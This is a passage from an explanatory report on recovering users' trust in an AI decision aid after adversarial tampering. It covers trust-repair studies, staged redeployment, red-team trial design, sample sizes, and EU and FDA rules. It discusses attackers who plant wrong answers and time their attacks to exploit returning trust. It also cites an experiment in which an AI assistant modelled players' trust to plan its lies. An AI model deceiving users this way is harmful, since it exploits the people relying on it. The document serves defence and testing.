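Restoring a signed clean copy of the model is safer than training the compromised one further, which can leave hidden behaviours in place. The re-test then needs to cover past cases with known answers, repeats of the attack, and new variants of it. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%, though a different kind of attack could still work.

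Users need to know immediately that the aid is out of service and which past cases are under review. But nobody should urge them to trust it before the re-test, because the defender doesn't yet know whether it is reliable.

### How far trust falls and how fast it recovers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet on a simulated AI's answers. Each participant got 60 questions with invented premises, so nobody could know the answers. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right.

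For one group, questions 11 to 15 brought five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence. The AI then behaved normally for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Total earned from question 19 |
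|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

Participants hardly raised their bets late in the session, and no group closed the gap with the control group. The low bets suggest that people no longer knew how to interpret the AI's confidence scores. Bets don't quite measure trust in the AI, since a participant could also bet 10 cents that it was wrong.

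Another group saw the AI give five right answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less than those of the group that saw five confidently wrong answers, but their later earnings were similar. They earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after the confidently wrong answers and 5.2 in the control group. An attack that only lowers confidence scores could therefore have lasting effects too.

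Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the AI was confidently wrong on only one of two subjects, trivia or mathematics, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. After an attack on skin photographs, a hospital should therefore expect doctors to doubt the aid's X-ray readings as well. Once the hospital has checked that the X-ray readings are unaffected, it can tell the doctors so.

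Trust and reliance can recover much faster after a single error. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people assessed 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after an error, whether early or late, but soon recovered. Reliance fell only after an early error, and it recovered too.

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 people investment advice over three rounds, from either an AI or a human expert. Some received bad advice in the second round and saw the fund lose money. Their trust fell sharply compared with people whose adviser stayed accurate (η² = 0.141). After one more accurate round, trust was above its starting level even among people who had received no explanation (4.73 on a seven-point scale, up from 4.55). That rise was only marginally significant,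 and trust also rose among people who had seen no error, so familiarity with the task may explain part of it.

Freel and colleagues seem to contradict Kahr and colleagues on timing. In Freel's study, 364 participants acted as either military operators or social media moderators, and each saw an image classifier label 14 pictures. Most groups saw one false alarm, which was mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. All the significant differences between individual groups were in the military task.

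But participants rated their trust only once, at the end. Those who saw the error first then saw 13 right answers, so trust may have been lower after late errors because it had no time to recover. Even in the military task, trust was not significantly lower after a severe error at the end than after one at the start. Kahr and colleagues' finding that early errors reduce reliance more is better evidence about lasting damage, and it fits the Beta model.

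How long recovery takes also depends on what researchers measure. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), a language model got question 3 of 20 wrong in a trivia task. Trust in the model then recovered far more slowly than ratings of how reliable its answers were. Peters and Scharlau found a similar lag in their experiment, so a defender who waits for trust ratings to recover may wait too long.

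None of this shows what happens over weeks of work. Dhuliawala and colleagues' sessions took under 7 minutes on average, and Han and Ko's took up to 20.

### Fifty-two right answers

The Beta model gives a rough idea of how much good performance it takes to repair trust. In the earlier example, where errors count triple, 11 right answers and 5 wrong ones left mean trust at 12/28, or 0.43. Each further right answer adds 1 to both numbers in the fraction, so after *n* of them

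mean trust = (12 + *n*) / (28 + *n*).

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives *n* = 52, since 64/80 is 0.8. The last stretch takes longest:

| Mean trust | Further right answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 52 |
| 0.92 (the level before the errors) | 180 |

These figures assume the repaired aid is always right. If it is right 95% of the time, its ordinary mistakes slow the recovery of trust, and mean trust takes about 149 answers to reach 0.8. If it is right 90% of the time, mean trust levels off at 0.75. A fixed trust score is therefore a poor target, because an aid can fully recover without users' trust reaching that score.

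A correct answer also counts toward recovery only if the user learns that it was correct. A doctor who finds out the true diagnosis in one case out of ten would need about 520 cases to see 52 confirmed successes. Promptly telling doctors whether the aid was right could shorten the recovery more than any change to the aid itself.

The weights are invented. Trust recovered faster than this in Han and Ko's experiment, where one accurate round was enough to restore it. It recovered more slowly among Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants after five confidently wrong answers. A hospital would have to fit the weights to its own users.

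### Apologies, promises, explanations and updates

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared messages an AI might show after a run of errors. A simulated AI identified shapes or animals for 300 people. It was right on 8 of the first 10 items, 2 of the next 10, and 8 of the last 10. Before the last 10, participants saw an apology, a promise to do better, a denial of responsibility, a notice that the AI's model had been updated, or no message. Each of these five conditions had 30 people in the shape task and 30 in the animal task.

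Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the bad phase. The table, derived from the paper's pairwise comparisons, shows how final trust differed from that of the group that saw no message. Trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, so the differences in points are roughly the same in standard deviations.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model updated | +0.71 | +0.72 |
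| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the update notice had a significantly different effect from no message. Some participants found the promise insincere or doubted that the AI could keep it, and some took the denial as an attempt to deceive them.

The update notice was the most effective message. It raised trust above its level in the first phase, although nobody had updated anything and the AI was right exactly as often as before. A defender should use such a notice only when it is true and the re-test supports it. An attacker who controls the display could show the same notice.

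The evidence that explanations restore trust is weaker than it first appears. Han and Ko told some participants what had caused the bad advice, what the system's limits were and how to interpret later recommendations. They report that this explanation helped trust recover (η² = 0.086), with a smaller effect on people's intention to rely on the adviser (η² = 0.023). Yet final trust was 4.75 with the explanation and 4.73 without it, so the reported effect must come mainly from the second-round ratings. By the paper's account, participants gave those ratings before they read the explanation.

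Martell and colleagues found no difference between showing confidence scores, explaining the system's capabilities, and giving users feedback and control. Every participant received one of the three, so the experiment can't show whether any of them works better than no intervention.

Demonstrated performance seems the best basis for restoring reliance, because it is the only method that gives users evidence about the aid. But it can also mislead them. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the odds that participants accepted an answer about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times higher if the AI had just been right about a familiar one. Doctors may see a repaired aid correctly identify obvious fractures and then trust it on faint lung nodules, where it could still be wrong.

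### Whether users forgive an attack more readily than a fault

Users who are told that an attacker caused the errors might stop blaming the aid, or they might trust it less because it seems easy to attack. No published experiment seems to have tested this by showing users of a decision aid the same errors and varying only the cause they were told. The closest studies put people in simulated self-driving cars.

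In *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan, 2023), people watched a car drive normally until its dashboard malfunctioned, then learned that a cyber-attack was to blame. Half read four positive statements about the company's response, and half read four negative ones. The positive statements led to higher trust in the car and, even more clearly, in the company. The reported statistics imply that the response accounts for about 18% of the variation in trust in the car and 38% of the variation in trust in the company, after allowing for the company's earlier security rating. These figures are uncertain because only 54 people gave usable data. Since every participant was told about an attack, the study can't show whether people forgive an attack more easily than a fault.

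In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people three rides in a simulated robot taxi. Trust averaged 3.42 out of 5 after a normal ride, 2.79 after an attacker silently changed the route, and 2.62 after a ransom demand locked the passenger's screen. Trust did not differ significantly between the two attacks, but people were less willing to use the service again after the ransom demand.

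In *Understanding Drivers' Trust After Software Malfunctions and Cyber Intrusions of Digital Displays*, 38 people experienced both a ransomware attack and a silent failure of the turn signals, and their trust fell more after the ransomware. These results don't suggest that people forgive an obvious attack, but the ransomware was also much easier to notice than the silent failure.

Once the defender has closed the route an attack used, users have good reason to discount the errors it caused, because those errors are weak evidence of how the aid will perform next. If the message led users to give the five errors half their usual weight, mean trust in the Beta example would be 0.59 instead of 0.43, and would reach 0.8 after 22 right answers instead of 52. But if the route is still open, the errors are the best available warning of what comes next. A supplier also has a motive to blame an attacker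 for an ordinary fault, so the message should include evidence of the attack.

A message after the re-test might read: "Between 3 and 9 May, someone altered skin photographs before the aid read them. We have reviewed every affected case and closed the upload route. On 400 recent photographs, the repaired aid was right on 381. We have not tested it against other kinds of attack." Like the update notice, this message usefully describes a specific technical change, but it also gives the test result that justifies relying on the aid again.

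### The danger of a fast recovery

A run of correct answers after an attack cannot replace finding the cause. An attacker who still has access can let the aid answer correctly until the defender has finished testing. In the Beta model, 52 correct answers restore trust to 0.8 whether or not the attacker has gone. The simulation of spaced attacks showed that an attacker who wants users to accept wrong answers gains when trust returns early.

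Waiting to use the aid again can also lead to mistakes. At the earlier accuracies of 95% for the aid and 70% for doctors alone, doctors working alone make 25 more mistakes per 100 decisions than they would by following a sound aid. If the repair has failed and the attacker still spoils 40 answers in 100, following the aid leads to 15 more mistakes than working alone. If all mistakes do equal harm, returning early is better on average whenever the repair is more than about 38% likely to have worked.

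That threshold is low because the calculation ignores that the attacker chooses which errors to plant. If each planted error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, following a compromised aid causes 375 more units of harm than working alone, while following a repaired one causes 25 fewer. The repair then has to be at least 94% likely to have worked before staff should follow the aid again. So the hospital should wait longest where a planted answer could do the most damage. It can shorten the wait by preparing the re-test cases before any attack.

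### A staged return to use

The plan below is for an aid that was right 95% of the time before the attack. The plan's thresholds come from calculation, and nobody has tested it with users.

| Stage | What doctors see | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | No recommendations | Staff have closed the attacker's route and listed the affected decisions |
| Silent running | No recommendations, while the aid answers live cases in the background | The aid is right on at least 372 of 400 confirmed cases, and 300 repeats and variants of the attack all fail |
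| Checked use | The aid's answer after the doctor's own, with a colleague deciding disagreements | The aid is right on 372 of another 400 cases, and doctors catch planted errors in an exercise as often as before the attack |
| Normal use | The usual display | Random checks continue |

If the defender tests the aid on 400 cases and requires at least 372 correct answers, an aid that is still right 95% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing, and one that has dropped to 90% has about a 2% chance. The defender should apply a threshold to each type of decision separately. If 360 of the cases are easy and 40 are hard, an aid that gets 349 easy cases and only 24 hard ones right would still pass overall with 373.

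The exercise with planted errors is necessary because the aid gives too few wrong answers in ordinary use. If the aid is right 95% of the time and doctors are right 70% of the time, a doctor would answer correctly at first and then receive wrong advice in only about 14 of 400 cases, too few to tell whether doctors' resistance to wrong advice has changed.

During normal use, the hospital can repeat the earlier check of 20 random cases every week and withhold the aid again if it fails. A sound aid would fail about once in 60 weeks. The aid should also return to the first stage after any confirmed new tampering, however good its recent record.

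The hospital should also compare how often doctors adopt the aid's advice now with how often they did before the attack. If they adopt more advice than before but catch fewer planted errors, the messages have restored too much trust, and the hospital should keep asking for first answers. If doctors still reject good advice after the aid has met every condition, the hospital can show each doctor how the aid's answers turned out for that doctor's recent patients, including the wrong answers.

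## Testing the whole defence with people

Measures that work well separately can interfere with each other. A doctor who has just dismissed two false alerts may pay less attention to a low confidence score, and one who has waited for a second opinion may rush the next scan. Only a trial in which people use an aid under attack, with every measure in place, can provide direct evidence about the whole defence.

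### Four groups and four phases

The defender assigns participants at random to four groups, which combine attack or no attack with defence or no defence. Everyone judges the same 100 past cases:

1. For 20 cases, participants work without the aid, which shows how accurate they are alone.
2. For the next 20, they use the aid with no attack and no defence, which gives a baseline for each person's reliance.
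3. For 40 cases, the attacker interferes with the aid in two of the groups. One attacked group and one unattacked group have the defence.
4. For the last 20, the attack is over, and the same two groups keep the defence.

The last phase measures lasting harm to reliance, as the second phase of the bird experiment did. The aid in that experiment was right on all 10 clean pictures, so Lu and colleagues could measure how often people rejected good advice but not how often they accepted bad advice. A better clean phase includes the aid's ordinary mistakes at their usual rate.

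The invented results below show how to interpret results from the attack phase. Each figure is the number of correct decisions out of 100. The first row shows the ordinary user from the earlier example, with 40 of the aid's answers spoiled.

| | No attack | Attack | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 67.5 | 20 |
| Defence | 87 | 77 | 10 |

This defence halves the harm from an attack, and when there is no attack it reduces correct decisions by 0.5 per 100. The test must include unattacked groups because some changes help everyone. A bigger screen, for example, might also raise the attacked group's score from 67.5 to 77, but it would raise the unattacked group's score too, so it should not count as a defence against attacks.

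The defender should name decision accuracy as the main measure before the trial starts, because a trial with many measures will probably produce a significant result on one of them by chance. The adoption and resistance rates then show whether any errors came from rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. Both rates require participants to give a first answer before they see the advice. Asking for first answers can change how people use the aid, so the defender can ask for them on a random half of the cases, unless they are part of the defence. The software should also record how long each decision takes, every alert on an unaltered case, and what the participant did after the alert.

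Trust ratings can help explain the results, but they can't show that a defence worked. Suppose an attacker corrupts 40 of an aid's 100 answers. One hospital reassures its doctors, who still trust the aid, follow every answer and get 55 decisions right. Another hospital switches the aid off, and its doctors trust it less but get 70 right on their own. The first hospital would score higher on a trust questionnaire. Ratings can also change when the aid stays the same. In an experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a false notice that the aid had been updated raised trust.

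### An attacker who knows the defence

The people who play the attacker need the detector's design, its alert thresholds and the wording of its messages. Otherwise the result will be misleading, as it was in many early detector studies. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current guide to attacks on machine learning, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) advise researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but note that few do this thoroughly because it is difficult and slow. A hospital should prefer an outside team, which has no reason to want the defence to pass.

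The attacker also needs to know how users behave. In the trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues, the assistant used a model of the players' trust to plan its lies. A trial could give its attacker the records from a pilot study for the same purpose.

The attacker should have the same amount of time and number of altered cases in both attacked groups, with and without the defence, but be free to choose the best attack for each. Using attacks designed to evade the detector in both groups will understate the defence's benefit, because part of that benefit is forcing the attacker to use weaker attacks. Using attacks designed for the undefended aid in both groups will overstate the benefit.

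If the attacking team gets nothing past the detector, the defender won't learn from the trial how users cope with an attack that succeeds. Vassilev and colleagues say that current defences against prompt injection are incomplete and that designers may have to assume some attacks will work. The defender should therefore also plant a few wrong answers directly on the screen, where the detector can't block them, and analyse them separately.

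One attack cannot represent both of an attacker's possible aims, so testing both takes another pair of groups or a second trial.

### How many people the trial needs

The bird experiment gives a rough starting point. Its effect on reliance was η² = 0.021. To convert this into a sample size, divide it by the share of the variation it leaves unexplained:

f² = 0.021 / (1 − 0.021) = 0.02145

participants needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² / f² = 7.85 / 0.02145 ≈ 366

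At the 5% level, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Adding 0.84 to the 1.96 gives the trial an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. By the same formula, the bird experiment, with 225 participants, had only about a 59% chance.

Showing that a defence halves this effect takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the effect itself. The effect is about 0.29 standard deviations, so the trial has to detect a gap of about 0.15 between the attack's effect without the defence and its effect with it. Detecting something half as large takes four times as many people. The gap is also a difference between two differences, each measured on half the participants, which doubles the standard error and multiplies the number by four again. The trial therefore needs 16 × 366, or about 5,850 people, with roughly 1,460 in each of the four groups.

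These numbers depend heavily on the size of the attack's effect. The 0.021 reflects only the timing of the attacks, and the difference between an attack and no attack could be much larger. In Han and Ko's study of investment advice, bad advice lowered trust by about 0.8 standard deviations, although reliance may fall less than trust.

| Effect of the attack (standard deviations) | People needed to detect it | To show that a defence removes it | To show that a defence halves it |
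|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 366 | 1,460 | 5,850 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 500 | 2,010 |
| 0.8 | 49 | 200 | 790 |

A pilot study with an undefended aid would show which row applies, and would be worth paying for before anyone recruits thousands of people.

### Fewer people through repeated measures

People differ in how readily they follow any aid, which makes the effect of an attack harder to detect. Measuring each person more than once removes some of this variation. If baseline reliance correlates at ρ with later reliance, adjusting for the baseline multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − ρ². Testing every participant both with and without an attack, while giving the defence to only half of them, multiplies the original number by (1 − ρ) / 2.

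| Correlation | Four groups, adjusted for baseline | Everyone tested with and without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,850 | 2,930 |
| 0.5 | 4,390 | 1,460 |
| 0.7 | 2,990 | 880 |

An attack changes how people behave afterwards, and the trial has to measure that change too. With the design in the last column, anyone who faces the attack first is therefore no longer an ordinary user in the clean session. Putting the clean session first for everyone avoids this problem, but then tiredness and practice can look like effects of the attack, as they could in the trivia experiment. The four groups with a baseline are safer for measuring after-effects. To measure accuracy during an attack, a trial could test everyone with and without the attack in random order, with several weeks between sessions.

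Measuring more decisions per person also helps, because ten decisions give a noisy estimate of how often someone follows the aid. If people's true rates average 70% and typically vary by 15 points, measuring 40 decisions instead of 10 cuts the number of participants needed by about a third. But a longer clean phase gives reliance more time to recover, so the average effect may shrink.

People who work together influence each other, so the 75 students in the trivia experiment, who played in teams, provided only 25 independent results. If a hospital assigns the defence to whole departments instead of individual doctors, the test will need more doctors than the table suggests.

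### Deception and realistic participants

Telling participants about the attack would make them look for it, whereas most real users will have no warning. Musaffar and colleagues told their players to form an opinion of the AI assistant but did not warn them that it would later work against them. An ethics board approved the experiment.

A medical trial needs stricter rules than a trivia game, where players lose only points, because a doctor might remember a persuasive false explanation about a drug. Like the exercises with planted errors, the trial should use only past or invented cases. Participants can agree beforehand to use an aid that may be wrong and to learn some details only at the end. The researchers should then give them a list of every false statement with its correction. A hospital that plans repeated exercises can ask staff for general consent once a year.

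Online workers are much easier to recruit than doctors. Workers in the bird experiment were paid a base rate of $1.20 for 26 pictures, and the analysis included only those who passed two attention checks. Dropping careless participants gives cleaner data, but it also removes the users who are easiest to deceive. Online workers have no patients or reputation at stake, and most can't judge a scan. They are suitable for trials that compare alert messages or confidence displays on everyday tasks and need thousands of people.

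The finished defence has to be tested with professionals, and few will be available. If 60 doctors were each tested with and without an attack, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.7, the smallest defence effect a trial could reliably detect would be about 0.56 standard deviations, nearly four times the 0.15 in the calculation above. A small trial that finds no significant benefit is therefore weak evidence either that the defence is useless or that it does no harm.

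### Simulated users

Simulated users are an inexpensive first stage of testing. Musaffar and colleagues tested language models in this role by replaying the human trivia games. The models saw who had been right in earlier rounds, the players' chat and everyone's current answers, and then divided the points as a human team would. They did not see the questions, whose answers were probably in their training data.

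Three of the models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini) scored slightly below the human teams, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly above them. The attack significantly lowered every model's score. The two models trained to reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, partly because they scored highest without an attack.

Musaffar and colleagues conclude that language models can replicate a human team's decision-making. The evidence is thin, because similar total scores can come from different choices. The models also read the players' chat, which noticeably raised GPT-4o-mini's score, so their input already contained some of the human judgement. If simulated users lose more to an attack than people do, testing a defence on them could exaggerate how much it would help. The experiment included no defence, so it does not show whether models respond to an alert or a low confidence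 score as people would.

Simpler simulations can be worse. Musaffar and colleagues adapted the Beta model to teams and used it to predict how a team it had not seen would divide its points. On average, its predictions were less accurate than assuming that everyone got an equal share. The neural network did best. The Beta model may still work for one person and one aid, as it did for Guo and Yang, but a defender should check that it does before building a simulation on it.

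A sensible way to check simulated users is to rerun a human experiment with them, choosing one whose results the model could not have seen in training, and compare how much each design feature changed decisions in the two versions. A simulation that passes can help eliminate poor designs, find faults in the trial software and give the attacking team something to practise on, but it cannot replace the human trial. A defender could run 5,850 simulated users in an afternoon and get a tiny p-value, but the result would describe the language model's behaviour rather than that of the hospital's doctors.

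### What current rules ask for

None of the rules and guidance below requires a test with users under attack.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The maker must enable them, as appropriate, to notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, override its output and stop it. A trial like the one above would be good evidence of effective oversight, but the article does not name any test with users. It also mentions overreliance but not underreliance, so it covers attacks that drive people away from a sound aid less fully.

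Awareness is a weak goal even for overreliance, since general warnings have had mixed results in experiments. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act places the duty to raise awareness mainly on the maker and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause overreliance.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness in the Act concerns accidental errors, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. An engineer who reports "adversarial robustness" is therefore mostly addressing the cybersecurity requirement. Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act regulates whole systems, whereas machine-learning research mostly studies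 models. A good score for a hardened model may not be enough if an attacker can change the explanation before it reaches the screen.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date from which both articles apply to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and university admissions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate proposal to move medical devices to another section of the Act's product list to reduce the burden on their makers. The technical standards that will specify how to comply are late, and they could still call for user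 tests.

NIST's guide is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. It recommends adversarial testing and judging accuracy and robustness together, so that a gain in one does not hide a loss in the other. Its advice on evaluation covers the defences but not users' decisions.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers users and attackers in separate guidance. Its final guidance on human factors, published on 29 May 2026, concerns whether people can use a device safely. According to Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, makers had often been unsure which devices needed such testing, especially for the 510(k) route, for devices similar to ones already on sale. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives recommendations on secure design, labelling and the documents a maker should submit. These recommendations are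 non-binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026). A maker could cover both subjects at once by running its user tests on an attacked device.

Separate FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft in February 2026, when *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) described its advice on human factors as fairly extensive. But the FDA regulates only some AI health tools as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). For the others, a hospital may have only its own criteria to go on.

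### Acceptance criteria before deployment

The criteria below are for a hospital, but an agency that assesses loans or benefit claims could use them with its own cases. The thresholds are starting points based on the earlier examples, and no regulator has endorsed them.

| What to check | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|
| Decisions under attack | Users get more right with the defended aid than alone, against each kind of attacker |
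| Dangerous errors | Users reject at least 255 of 300 wrong answers planted on the highest-stakes cases |
| Ordinary use | The defence costs less than it is likely to save |
| False alarms | At most 2 strong alerts per 1,000 unaltered cases |
| Reliance after an attack | Users adopt right advice nearly as often as an unattacked group, with a gap of more than 5 points ruled out |
| Time | Decisions take at most 10% longer |
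| Trust | No pass mark |

Sixty doctors are enough for the first check, because each doctor's decisions with the aid under attack can be compared with the same doctor's decisions without it. Suppose each doctor decides 40 cases alone and 40 with the defended aid under attack. On average they get 70% right alone and 77% right with the aid, and the benefit typically varies by 8 points between doctors. The estimated gain of 7 points would then have a margin of error of about 3 points. In the invented trial results, the defended aid passes and the undefended one fails, because the undefended aid's users get 67.5% of decisions right under attack, compared with 70% alone.

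If doctors reject 255 of 300 planted errors, or 85%, their true rejection rate is unlikely to be below 80%. Showing five errors to each of 60 doctors would be enough, though a few careless doctors could make the result less certain than a sample of 300 would normally be. For errors that could kill a patient, the hospital should require a rejection rate above 85%.

The defence's effect is hardest to test in ordinary use, when there is no attack. In the invented results, the defence prevents 9.5 mistakes per 100 decisions under attack and adds 0.5 per 100 otherwise. If all mistakes do equal harm, it is worthwhile only if at least 5% of decisions are made under attack. If the true share is 1%, the defence is worthwhile only if it adds no more than about 0.1 mistakes per 100 decisions in ordinary use. A trial would need more than a million decisions per group to rule out an increase that small.

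If the defence acts only on flagged cases, the hospital can instead calculate how many right decisions would be lost. Suppose the software withholds the aid's answer after a strong alert and otherwise changes nothing. If it does this on 0.2% of unaltered cases, and each withheld answer lowers the chance of a right decision by 25 percentage points, the loss is 0.05 right decisions per 100 unaltered cases, which is within the limit. The hospital can't do this calculation for a permanent warning or a forced delay, because they affect every case. This is a strong reason to prefer measures that act only when something looks wrong.

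Measuring reliance after an attack takes more participants than most hospitals have. To rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points between groups, each group needs about 1,100 cases in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the aid's advice was right. A participant who gives a first answer on 10 of 20 clean cases supplies two or three of these, so each group needs about 400 people. Suppliers or groups of hospitals will have to run that trial, and a buyer should ask for its results, including who attacked the aid and what they knew about the defence.

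If a supplier has no such results, the hospital can still run the smaller checks with its own doctors. An aid that passes them could start in the checked stage of the recovery plan, where doctors answer first and a colleague settles any disagreement. The hospital should repeat the checks whenever the supplier changes the model or the detector, because the old results came from a different system.
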